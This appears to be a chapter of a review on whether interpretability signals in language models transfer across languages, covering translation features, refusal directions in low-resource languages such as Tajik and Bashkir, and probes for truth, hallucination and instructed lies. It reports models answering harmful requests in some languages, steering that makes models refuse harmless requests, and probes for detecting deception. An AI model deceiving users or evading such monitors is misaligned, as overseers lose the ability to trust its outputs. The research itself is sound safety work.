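Nguyen and colleagues ran the search in four settings, two of them with Chinese instructions and one with no English at all. In Gemma 2, 22 features passed the first two steps in all four settings, as did, coincidentally, 22 in Gemma 3. But only one feature in each model clearly behaved as predicted in the causal test. The table shows the changes in COMET score for Gemma 2's successful feature, number 5717 in layer 10, and for number 8119 in layer 24, which failed.

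| Translation and language of instruction | 5717 doubled | 5717 removed | 8119 doubled | 8119 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, English | +4.61 | −5.85 | +1.80 | −3.07 |
| Chinese to English, Chinese | +2.33 | −0.49 | −1.13 | +0.84 |
| Chinese to Japanese, Chinese | +5.22 | −3.96 | +1.01 | −1.89 |
| Chinese to Japanese, English | +3.66 | −4.79 | +0.91 | −1.44 |

Both effects of feature 8119 on translation from English to Chinese reversed when the model translated into English. This may be because the feature pushes the output away from English, which helps only when the answer should be in another language. Someone who tested only English-to-Chinese translation might have accepted 8119 as a weaker translation feature.

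Most of the other failed features had small effects, or effects in the wrong direction, even in the English-to-Chinese setting. Since they never had the predicted effect, we can learn little from them about whether effects transfer between languages. Their failure is evidence against treating a feature as important because it keeps appearing.

Gemma 2's successful feature transferred well. Nguyen and colleagues tested it in 23 settings, adding Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In all 23, doubling the feature improved translation, by 1.0 to 7.5 points, and removing it made translation worse. Gemma 3's successful feature had the predicted effects in 22 of the 23 settings, though some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The exception was Arabic-to-English translation with an Arabic instruction.

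The feature seems to affect whether the model translates at all, more than which words it chooses. When asked to translate English into Chinese, Gemma 2 failed to answer in Chinese 35.6% of the time with the feature unchanged. Doubling the feature cut this to 21.9%. Removing it raised the rate to 52.9%, and the model sometimes summarised the text in English instead. Doubling the feature did not consistently help with summarising or recognising names, so it doesn't improve multilingual performance in general.

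This is good evidence that a feature can have the same effect across languages, but it concerns only one feature in each of two models from the same company. Translation is also an unusually favourable case, because every example involves two languages. It would be risky to assume the same of refusal, which researchers usually study as a single direction rather than as a dictionary entry.

Nguyen and colleagues also changed only one feature at a time, and features can act together. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 for features that were much more active in one language than in others. Removing the top two French features from Gemma 2 made it worse at predicting French text but had almost no effect on Japanese. In some layers, removing both features together harmed French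 prediction more than the sum of removing each alone. Some of the 21 failed translation features might therefore matter in combination. An English-only search can also miss features, like these French ones, that the model relies on mainly in another language.

### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

All of this assumes that features are stable, but an autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce a different dictionary of features for the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting numbers. They counted a feature as shared if it had a match in the other dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 42% in the much smaller Pythia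 160M.

A feature with a convincing label may not reappear in another dictionary. One feature was labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the label predicted its activity well, but the feature had no real counterpart in the second dictionary. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model actually uses.

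Later work makes this less worrying for the features that matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early English model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were also more often about surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, which are unlikely to carry over to another script.

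The unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of the activation space with different directions, so they weren't just noise. Similarly, we can describe any point on a map by its distance north and east, or by its distance north-east and north-west. Two teams could therefore find different features in the same model and both describe it correctly.

The 75% figure may not apply to a modern national model. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger models and larger dictionaries. The two experiments also examined activations from different parts of the network and used different matching rules.

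The small amount of text available in low-resource languages is another problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million word pieces. For one common type of autoencoder on Gemma 2, the version trained on 5 million word pieces reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the full version, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Features that matched only moderately could have unrelated labels, such as medical words in one autoencoder and mathematical expressions in the other. A team that trains an autoencoder on a small national corpus could therefore get good reconstruction scores but find features that another run would not.

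### What an English label tells an auditor

Karne's data suggest that an auditor who monitors a model in Serbian using a feature labeled in English can trust the feature more when it is active than when it is inactive. In layer 53, the features were active on 92.7% of the English paraphrases and 5.5% of unrelated English sentences, a ratio of about 17 to 1. In Serbian Cyrillic, they were active on 65.4% of the matching sentences and 3.7% of the unrelated ones, a ratio of about 18 to 1, so an active feature was roughly as informative in Serbian as in English.

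The features failed to activate on 7.3% of texts that matched their topic in English, but on 34.6% in Serbian Cyrillic. So if an auditor reads 1,000 Serbian documents and the "deception" feature never activates, that is weak evidence that the documents contain no deception. These rates come from topics such as travel and politics, and the study's design probably exaggerates the difference, so they are only a rough guide to how a safety feature would behave.

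The auditor could measure the miss rate directly by translating a few hundred sentences that contain the concept and running them through the model. Karne also suggests that directories could choose their example texts from several languages, or mark features that respond unevenly to translations of the same text. If a finding depends on one feature, Ghosh and colleagues would also have the auditor check that the feature reappears in another autoencoder. Anyone using a feature to change the model's behaviour has to test the effect in the target language, since feature 8119 looked right until the model had to translate into English.

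## Does the internal signal for refusing harmful requests work in every language?

The best-known claim about a universal internal signal is that a direction that makes a model refuse harmful requests in one language does the same in others. The evidence for this is good in languages where the model already refuses most harmful requests. But in languages where the model answers most of them, adding the English direction to mid-sized models has typically stopped only about half of the harmful answers.

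### How researchers find a refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction r as in the complaint example, by subtracting the average activation on 128 harmless requests from the average on 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at several positions at the end of the prompt, then kept the direction with the strongest effect on refusal.

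Adding the direction r to the activations made the models refuse even harmless requests. One model declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing r made the models refuse less, which is further evidence that they use it.

Even in English, a single refusal direction is a simplification. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between them was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The directions differed mainly in how they changed the wording of the refusal.

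### The claim of universality

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated Arditi and colleagues' prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate. They first measured *compliance*, the share of harmful requests a model answers instead of refusing, on 572 requests per language. They translated the responses back into English for an automatic judge, WildGuard. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

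The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

The parallel directions are stronger evidence than high similarity between raw activations would be. Each direction is a difference between two averages, so anything common to all activations cancels out, including the narrow cone that made CKA misleading. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and could differ in ways other than harmfulness, such as length. Those differences would remain after translation and make the directions look more alike across languages.

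If the directions agree, why do models comply more outside English? Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance from others of its own kind and b its average distance from the other kind:

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

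If a harmful request's average distance is 6 from other harmful requests and 10 from harmless ones, its score is (10 − 6)/10, or 0.4. A score near 0 means the two groups overlap. In Llama, the average score was 0.496 for English and between 0.218 and 0.317 for German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, which had the highest of those four scores, and only 3.5% in German, which had the lowest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a tight cluster, which raises the score even though the cluster is poorly separated from the harmless one.

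### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14, so it could have been a special case. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to the same dataset and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Compliance | Compliance after adding the English direction | Share of compliance removed | Separation (silhouette score) |
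|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 96% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 53% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 53% | 0.065 |

The share of compliance removed is the fall in compliance divided by its starting value. With Ivanova's rounded figures, this is (0.24 − 0.01)/0.24 = 0.96 for Belarusian, (0.88 − 0.41)/0.88 = 0.53 for Bashkir and (0.92 − 0.43)/0.92 = 0.53 for Tajik. For Yoruba in Gemma, it is (0.58 − 0.28)/0.58 = 0.52. The English direction therefore removed about half of the compliance in Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba, the three languages where compliance started highest. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the figures come from two models.

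How often the model still complies matters more to users. Even with the English direction added, it answered 43 of every 100 harmful requests in Tajik, compared with 24 in Belarusian without the direction.

Only the refusal direction computed from Belarusian prompts was parallel to the English one. At the layer Ivanova used, the cosine similarity between the Bashkir and English directions was about −0.01, so they were unrelated. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts did not reliably change refusal in any language, including Bashkir and Tajik. But the Bashkir direction was more similar to the English one at later layers, and the Tajik direction at earlier ones, so part of the mismatch may come from comparing them only at the layer that works best for English.

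The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern, since Yoruba has about 47 million and Belarusian about 5 million. Belarusian may benefit from its similarity to Russian, which has far more text and uses the same script. Tajik is just as close to Persian but uses a different script, and seems to have gained little from the similarity. This is only a guess, because the comparison covers so few languages.

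These results come from one model and from machine translations. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, checked the translations using Russian and some knowledge of Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. A poor translation could hide the harmful part of a request, which would raise compliance and lower separation even if the refusal mechanism worked.

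The automatic judge, WildGuard, is another weakness because its compliance rate counts every response that isn't a refusal, including confused or useless answers. In Belarusian, the model complied with 24% of harmful requests, but Ivanova's measure of successful attacks was 16%. The reported confidence intervals are narrow, but they cover only chance variation between prompts, not errors in translation or judging.

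### What "universal" leaves out

The title of Wang and colleagues' paper limits the claim to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses harmful requests reliably. This is much weaker than claiming that the direction works in every language, because it covers only languages that already show the behaviour the direction is supposed to control. A developer who wants to protect Tajik speakers learns little from it, because the claim excludes languages like Tajik, in which the model does not refuse reliably.

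A developer also can't use the restricted claim to predict how the model will behave in a new language. Someone first has to measure how often the model refuses in that language, and that measurement already shows whether there is a problem.

The boundary between aligned and misaligned languages is also unclear. Wang and colleagues highlight languages in which compliance with harmful requests exceeds 10%. In Qwen2.5-7B, compliance was 13.5% in German, 14.9% in Chinese and 21.0% in Thai, yet they treat all three languages as safety-aligned. Belarusian, at 24.7% in the larger Qwen model, also behaved much like an aligned language. Ivanova's conclusion that universality is a matter of degree fits the data better than a division into two groups.

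### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

A model might answer a harmful request in Tajik because it fails to detect the harm, or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse. The first problem requires better training in Tajik, while a small adjustment might fix the second.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested the internal refusal signal in 23 languages on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. They rarely refused harmless requests in either group of languages, so they weren't simply failing to follow instructions.

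Aziz and colleagues then computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored every request along it. The score still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and fewer reached the range where the model refuses. The complaint alarm had the same problem, since it ranked every Thai review correctly but never went off.

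In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found something similar in Sarvam-30B, an Indian model for English and the major Indian languages. They paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, which reduces the risk that the direction reflects differences in topic or style. In the middle of the network, the English direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam directions. But the average harmful and harmless requests were at least one and a half times as far apart in English as in any of the other five languages.

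The languages diverge later in the network. Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each word piece through a few of many specialised sub-networks called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most strongly related to harmfulness. In layer 11, English shared five to seven of these with each Indian language. By the last layer, it shared at most two. They propose that this is why a model can detect harm in every language but refuse in only some, though they did not show that the change of experts causes the failure.

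*Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from individual neurons. Languages that shared more safety-related connections with English were generally safer.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, disagree that the signal is shared. They tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts corrected by native speakers. For each language, they measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the direction that separates them in English, as a percentage of the English gap. The result was below 10% in nearly every case and negative in several, meaning that harmful requests lay slightly towards the harmless side. The main exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

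The two results conflict for Swahili in Qwen2.5. Aziz and colleagues could tell harmful requests from harmless ones well above chance, while Oppong and colleagues found a retained signal of about −1%. The choice of layer is unlikely to explain this, because the two groups used adjacent layers, 15 and 16. But Aziz and colleagues used a direction computed from ten languages instead of English alone, and the two groups used different prompts. Nobody has tested which difference matters.

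Oppong and colleagues also did not intervene in the models, and they note that Amharic text breaks into so many fragments that their measurements may be distorted. The evidence for a shared but weak signal is therefore stronger for the languages and models tested by Aziz and colleagues and by Kompella and Mahajan than for languages such as Twi, for which there is only the negative result.

### Using the direction as protection

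A model that refuses everything would have zero compliance, so a useful remedy must not make it refuse harmless requests. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) shows that the refusal rate can be misleading. When Faruna strengthened the English direction in Llama 3 8B, the model refused far more harmful requests in Yoruba and Igala, but it also refused every harmless one. In the smaller models, many apparent refusals were replies expressing uncertainty about the language. Some of the improvement in Bashkir and Tajik could also come from such replies.

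Faruna's results look much better for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, where refusals of harmful requests rose by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. In a manual check, most of the Yoruba and Igala refusals were genuine. But Faruna did not measure how often this model refused harmless requests, so part of the gain may come from the model refusing requests of all kinds. Faruna also reports that the method fails in Arabic, whereas Wang and colleagues found that adding the direction consistently reduced compliance across the languages they tested, including Arabic.

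Aziz and colleagues avoided blanket refusal by using a small classifier to decide whether a request was harmful, then pushing the model towards refusing or answering accordingly. They measured success as the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. Averaged over the three models and six low-resource languages, this difference rose from 34 to 54.5 percentage points when they calibrated the classifier with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

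Those examples were essential for Llama, where the difference rose from 26.6 to 41.5 points with them but fell to 19.0 without them. A national developer could easily collect 64 examples, but the result would still be far from reliable, because the three models on average refused only 67.2% of harmful requests and also refused 12.7% of harmless ones.

The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% occurred because the classifier labelled a harmful request as harmless, an error that better calibration could reduce. In Qwen, 68% occurred even though the classifier had correctly identified the request and the method had added the direction. To prevent failures like these, the developer probably has to train the model to refuse in the language itself. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) found that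 training a 70-billion-parameter Llama in 12 European languages left far fewer harmful answers in the lower-resource ones than training it only in English (0.77% against 9.06%). An 8-billion-parameter model, however, did better with English alone.

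## Do internal signals of truth, ignorance and lying carry over from English?

Internal signals of honesty would be especially valuable because a false answer looks much like a true one, whereas users can see when a model refuses. In English, researchers have found signals that separate true statements from false ones, answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and instructed lies from honest answers. Similar signals are usually present in other languages that the model handles reasonably well. But a detector trained on English often loses accuracy in another language, and in some models it does no better than guessing.

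### A direction for truth

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) studied how Llama 2 represents simple statements such as "The city of Lyon is in France." It found a truth direction from true and false statements, using the same method as for the complaint direction. Directions found on one kind of statement also worked on others, and changing the activations along them made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

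The direction might only track which words usually occur together. Negated statements help rule this out, because the most likely word can make them false. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model gives France the highest probability of any country. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a check with a classifier that uses only the wording. After training on statements about cities and their negations, it scored 50% on negated statements about the meaning of Spanish words, while the original probes scored 96% and 99%. The probes' advantage was less clear in two other transfers.

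Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, translated the city statements into 15 other languages with Google Translate and trained a new probe for each. In Gemma 7B, accuracy was 99% in English, German, French, Spanish and Indonesian, 76% in Hindi and 54% in Oriya, another Indian language. In Qwen-7B, a Chinese model, it was 98% in German but only 88% in Chinese, 50% in Hindi and 39% in Tamil. Guessing should give about 50%, so the 39% is odd and may come from how the statements were divided between training and testing. Translation errors could also have lowered the scores.

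Each probe was trained and tested in the same language, so these results show where a truth signal is present, but not whether the English direction can detect it.

### Known names and hallucination neurons

Ferrando and colleagues, also studying English, used sparse autoencoders to find directions that indicate whether a model knows an entity, such as a person or a place. Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how such a signal could affect the answer. The model declines to answer by default, but features for known names switch this default off. If they switch it off for a name the model recognises but knows little about, the model may invent an answer.

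Nobody seems to have published a test of these features in another language. A footballer's name in Thai script breaks into different word pieces from the same name in English, so it might not still switch off the default refusal.

The same is true of *H-neurons*, the neurons that Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used to predict hallucinations in *H-Neurons*. They sampled answers to trivia questions from six models and measured how much each neuron contributed as the model produced its answer. They then trained a classifier to predict hallucinations from these measurements, penalising it for using many neurons. Using fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, the classifier was 70 to 84% accurate on trivia questions, compared with 56 to 68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. On questions about invented things, accuracy ranged from 43% in one Llama model to 97% in another.

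Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply, of which hallucination is one result.

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Hallucination detection held up in Gemma 3 4B, with an AUROC of 81% on trivia and 97% on biomedical questions, though only 63% on ordinary web questions. The causal effect was small. Switching off the nine selected neurons lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. This effect is hard to interpret because the marking rules counted refusals as wrong answers. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated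 with neurons that the classifier had left out, so the selected neurons are not a unique set of "hallucination neurons".

Even within English, the signal may depend on the subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found that detectors' AUROC fell from 78% in the field they were trained on to 56% in another. The six fields included moral reasoning and code faults, which are further from trivia than biomedical questions are. A developer therefore has little reason to trust an English H-neuron detector in another language without testing it.

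### Can a probe recognise unanswerable questions in Khmer?

The most detailed work on transfer across languages is by Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*. They study the *knowledge boundary*, the line between what a model knows and what it doesn't, with three datasets:

- *FreshQAParallel* pairs questions that have a false premise with similar questions that don't. "When did Google release ChatGPT?" becomes answerable if OpenAI replaces Google. The questions are in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao.
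- *SeaRefuse* contains questions about real and invented entities in English, Chinese, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese.
- *TrueFalseMultiLang* contains true and false statements on six topics in English, Spanish, German, Italian, Portuguese, French, Indonesian and Thai.

GPT-4o translated the first and third datasets, and linguists checked the results. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each layer and language, Xiao and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the last word piece, then tested it on the other languages without further training. With eight languages, this gives 64 scores per layer.

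On the false-premise questions, transfer in Qwen2.5-7B was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19 of 28. In Llama, it was best in the middle layers. Transfer declined towards the final layers in both models, which fits the three-phase account. The general pattern also held in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

Khmer was the hardest language to transfer to. Even at the best layer, a probe trained on English fell from 89% accuracy in English to 79% in Khmer, which is still far above chance but nearly doubles the error rate. Probes trained on Khmer lost less accuracy when applied to other languages. Xiao and colleagues infer that English activations contain the features a Khmer probe uses, while Khmer activations lack some of the features an English probe uses. Part of the asymmetry may arise because a Khmer probe's accuracy is lower to begin with and so has less room to fall.

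The labels also limit what we can learn from these probes about ignorance. They record whether a question has an answer, which is the same for every model and language. But a model might know who founded a company when asked in English and not when asked in Khmer, and the dataset would label both questions as answerable. The invented entities in SeaRefuse come closer to testing the known-name features. In Xiao and colleagues' plots, a direction computed from all five languages together separated real entities from invented ones. This suggests that one direction can work for several languages, but it does not test whether the features found in English also work in other languages.

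### Two ways to repair the mismatch

If Khmer activations differ consistently from English ones, a developer can correct for the difference and keep the English probe. Xiao and colleagues tried two corrections that use translated questions but need no new labels.

*Mean shifting* calculates the average activation in each language and adds the difference to every Khmer activation:

h′ = h + (English average − Khmer average)

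*Linear projection* also corrects for rotation and stretching. It fits a matrix W to bring the Khmer activations as close as possible to the English activations for the same questions, then replaces each h with hW.

Suppose a model has only two activations per question, and the English probe classifies a question as having a false premise whenever the first activation is above zero. Questions A and B have false premises, and C and D do not.

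| Question | English | Khmer | Khmer after mean shifting | Khmer after linear projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (false premise) | (2, 7) | (9, 7) | (5, 7) | (2, 7) |
| B (false premise) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| C (sound) | (−2, 5) | (3, 5) | (−1, 5) | (−2, 5) |
| D (sound) | (−2, 3) | (1, 3) | (−3, 3) | (−2, 3) |

Without a correction, the probe classifies all four Khmer questions as having a false premise, because every first number is positive. The English average is (0, 4) and the Khmer average is (4, 4), so mean shifting subtracts 4 from each first number. This makes the probe right about A, C and D but not B, because the first Khmer number mixes the two English ones. Linear projection, fitted on the paired questions, undoes the mixing by subtracting the second number from the first, and the probe is then right about all four.

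The real results followed the same pattern. Mean shifting improved transfer considerably, and linear projection brought accuracy close to that of probes trained and tested in the same language. In Qwen2.5-14B, the best accuracy for Khmer was 88%, achieved by projecting Khmer activations into the Malay space and using a Malay probe. For Lao, a Thai probe worked best, at 87%. These figures are for the best combination of layer and probe language, which a developer would struggle to identify without labelled Khmer questions.

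After projection, Khmer probes worked better on other languages than on Khmer itself. Xiao and colleagues suggest that projecting English activations into the Khmer space removes details irrelevant to the task.

Further training can also help. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to translate questions from Khmer into English, probe accuracy at the best layer rose by an average of 2.3%, to 88%. The training data did not label which questions were answerable, so a team adapting a model to its own language might improve this signal without trying to.

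### What the probe reads and what the model says

A probe that detects a false premise is of little help to the user if the model answers the question anyway. On the false-premise questions, Qwen2.5-7B's own answers were right 31% of the time in English, 20% in Vietnamese, 8% in Khmer and under 1% in Lao. When Xiao and colleagues added a hint that the premise might be false, accuracy rose to 42% in English and 44% in Vietnamese, but only to 12% in Khmer and 2% in Lao.

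They take this as evidence that the models have information they don't fully use. But they tested the hint only on questions with false premises, so a model that became more likely to reject any question's premise would also have improved. The tiny gain in Lao suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model had more basic difficulties in that language. The 72-billion-parameter version did much better in Lao, scoring 31% before the hint and 38% after it.

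Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct comparison in *Fair Fact-Checking*. They asked eight models whether 1,500 claims in eight languages were true or false. For each language, they compared the models' verdicts with the predictions of a linear probe on the model's activations. In Arabic, the verdicts of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had an AUROC of 52%, barely better than guessing, while the probe reached 87%.

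Averaged over the eight models, verdicts scored 87.0% in English and 82.3% in the other languages, a gap of about 4.6 points. The probes scored 93.5% and 91.0%, a gap of about 2.5 points. Ahmad and colleagues therefore attribute a little over half of the verdict gap to weaker information about truth in the activations, and the rest to the models' failure to turn that information into a verdict. Some of the probes' advantage is probably unrelated to language, since they learned from labelled claims and also beat the verdicts in English.

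Their remedy applies a mean shift and a rotation at up to three layers while the model runs. It closed 75% of the gap on average. It raised Llama's Arabic score from 52% to 84%, but DeepSeek-67B's only from 64% to 66%.

A linear map not restricted to rotation, similar to Xiao and colleagues' projection, made verdicts worse than no correction (78.6% against 82.0%). Ahmad and colleagues explain that 750 pairs of claims are too few to determine an unrestricted map between thousands of coordinates, so the map distorts new activations. They also feed the corrected activations back into the model, where later layers can amplify any distortion, whereas Xiao and colleagues' corrected activations only have to suit a probe. A projection that is good enough for monitoring may therefore be unsafe for changing answers.

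### Detecting the model's own hallucinations

The probes above mostly classify ready-made statements and questions. Hallucination detectors have a more practical task, checking answers the model has just produced.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, trained detectors on the internal states of four Mistral and Llama models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. When the detectors were trained and tested in the same language, they lost much less accuracy outside English than the models' answers did. (How often models hallucinate in each language is a separate matter.)

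Detectors trained only on English did much worse. On questions about capitals, one based on the model's attention (the weights it gives to earlier words) averaged an AUROC of about 80% in English but only about 52% in Urdu. In Urdu, a detector trained on Urdu reached 70%, and one trained on all five languages reached 67%. So the signal was present in Urdu, but the English-trained detector failed to detect it.

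*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the model. The study asked six models 772 questions in English and Arabic from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and used GPT-4o to label the answers. Its detector was a small neural network that used changes in activations and attention from layer to layer, along with the probability the model assigned to each token. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test language.

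| Model | English to English | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 69.9% | 64.7% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| SILMA-9B | 70.0% | 78.9% | 43.3% | 43.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 67.3% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 71.5% | 79.4% | 63.4% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8% | 70.6% | 66.7% | 59.7% |
| Aya-23-8B | 82.9% | 76.0% | 73.4% | 57.3% |

In Phi-4-mini, the English detector worked as well on Arabic as the Arabic detector did. In Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, it was no better than guessing, and in SILMA, an Arabic adaptation of Gemma 2, it was worse than guessing. ALLaM and SILMA still gave a usable signal when the detector was both trained and tested in Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that heavy training on Arabic weakens its alignment with English. Two models are too few to establish this, particularly with fewer than 200 test questions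 in each language, but the result gives national developers reason to be cautious about reusing an English detector.

A difference in scale between the two languages can't easily explain these failures, because Alansari and colleagues adjusted every input to have the same distribution in English and Arabic before testing transfer. This adjustment goes further than mean shifting. Aya's detector lost only 3 points on Arabic when trained on English instead of Arabic, but it lost 26 points on English when trained on Arabic instead of English. The results therefore don't support a general rule that transfer towards English is easier.

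A second dataset, HalluScore, contains questions written for Arabic. Aya's English detector scored 75.6% on it and ALLaM's scored 57.7%, so changing both the questions and the language did not always lower scores more than changing the language alone.

Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) report much higher figures in *MULTIHALUDET*. Their detector combines information from layers throughout the network. They tested it on HaluEval and TriviaQA, two question-and-answer sets that Gemini 2.5 Flash translated from English. Each cell gives the AUROC for Mistral-7B, then Llama 2 7B.

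| Language | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4% / 98.5% | 98.3% / 98.2% |
| French | 96.2% / 95.8% | 95.5% / 94.9% |
| Bangla | 89.1% / 88.4% | 87.6% / 86.3% |
| Amharic | 78.5% / 76.2% | 75.8% / 73.4% |

Alvi and colleagues present this as generalisation across languages, but they don't specify that the detector learned only from English. If it also learned from the translated examples, the table shows that the signal is present in each language, but not whether an English detector would work in Amharic.

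The detector also classified answers that neither model had written. For TriviaQA, the correct answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from a small Gemma model, so a detector could score well by using differences in style between the two sources. This may partly explain why these scores are so much higher than those in *CrossHallu*, where each model produced all the answers itself.

### Lies told on instruction

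Deception is a narrower problem than hallucination, because the model has to say something false when it has the information to answer correctly. Most research on detecting it uses English. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), for example, trained probes for different types of deception and left other languages as an open question. Even in English, the probe designed for a particular type was among the three best at detecting that type in only 8 of 16 cases.

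*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) did test other languages, with apparently perfect results. Nyoma asked Qwen2.5-1.5B questions about capital cities, either directly to get honest answers or, to get lies, after telling it to play a fiction game in which the correct answer was wrong.

Nyoma recorded the activations for 48 neutral English prompts, then described each new activation by its cosine similarity to each of the 48. A probe trained on these similarities in English, rather than on the activations themselves, separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 100%. The prompts for lies were longer, but the result did not change when Nyoma added filler to the honest ones to match their length.

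However, the probe may have detected the instruction rather than the lie. In the language test, all of the lies and none of the honest answers followed a request to play a game. A classifier that recognised such a request in any language would also score 100%, even with prompts of matched length. When a model deceives its user spontaneously, its prompt contains no such instruction, so this kind of probe might miss the deception.

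Nyoma partly addressed this problem in a separate experiment, which trained the probe on lies from the fiction game and tested it on lies from a game in which the model had to make the user believe something false, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 87% within the same model family and 82% between families. Some of the signal is therefore not specific to one kind of instruction. But the model was still told to deceive in both games, and the experiment did not vary the language.

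Causal tests did not support the idea that the probe had found a mechanism for lying. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for eight questions never produced a plausible false answer, and subtracting it from the activations for lies never restored the correct one.

Spontaneous lies are also difficult to collect. When Nyoma used social pressure instead of an instruction to lie, the model gave in on only 1 of 27 facts it could answer correctly. A convincing test would need many cases in which a model lied without being instructed to, and evidence that it could retrieve the correct answer in the language of the conversation. That evidence is harder to get outside English. A model that names the wrong capital in Khmer may be lying, or it may be able to retrieve the right one only when asked in English.

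## Do models make things up more often outside English?

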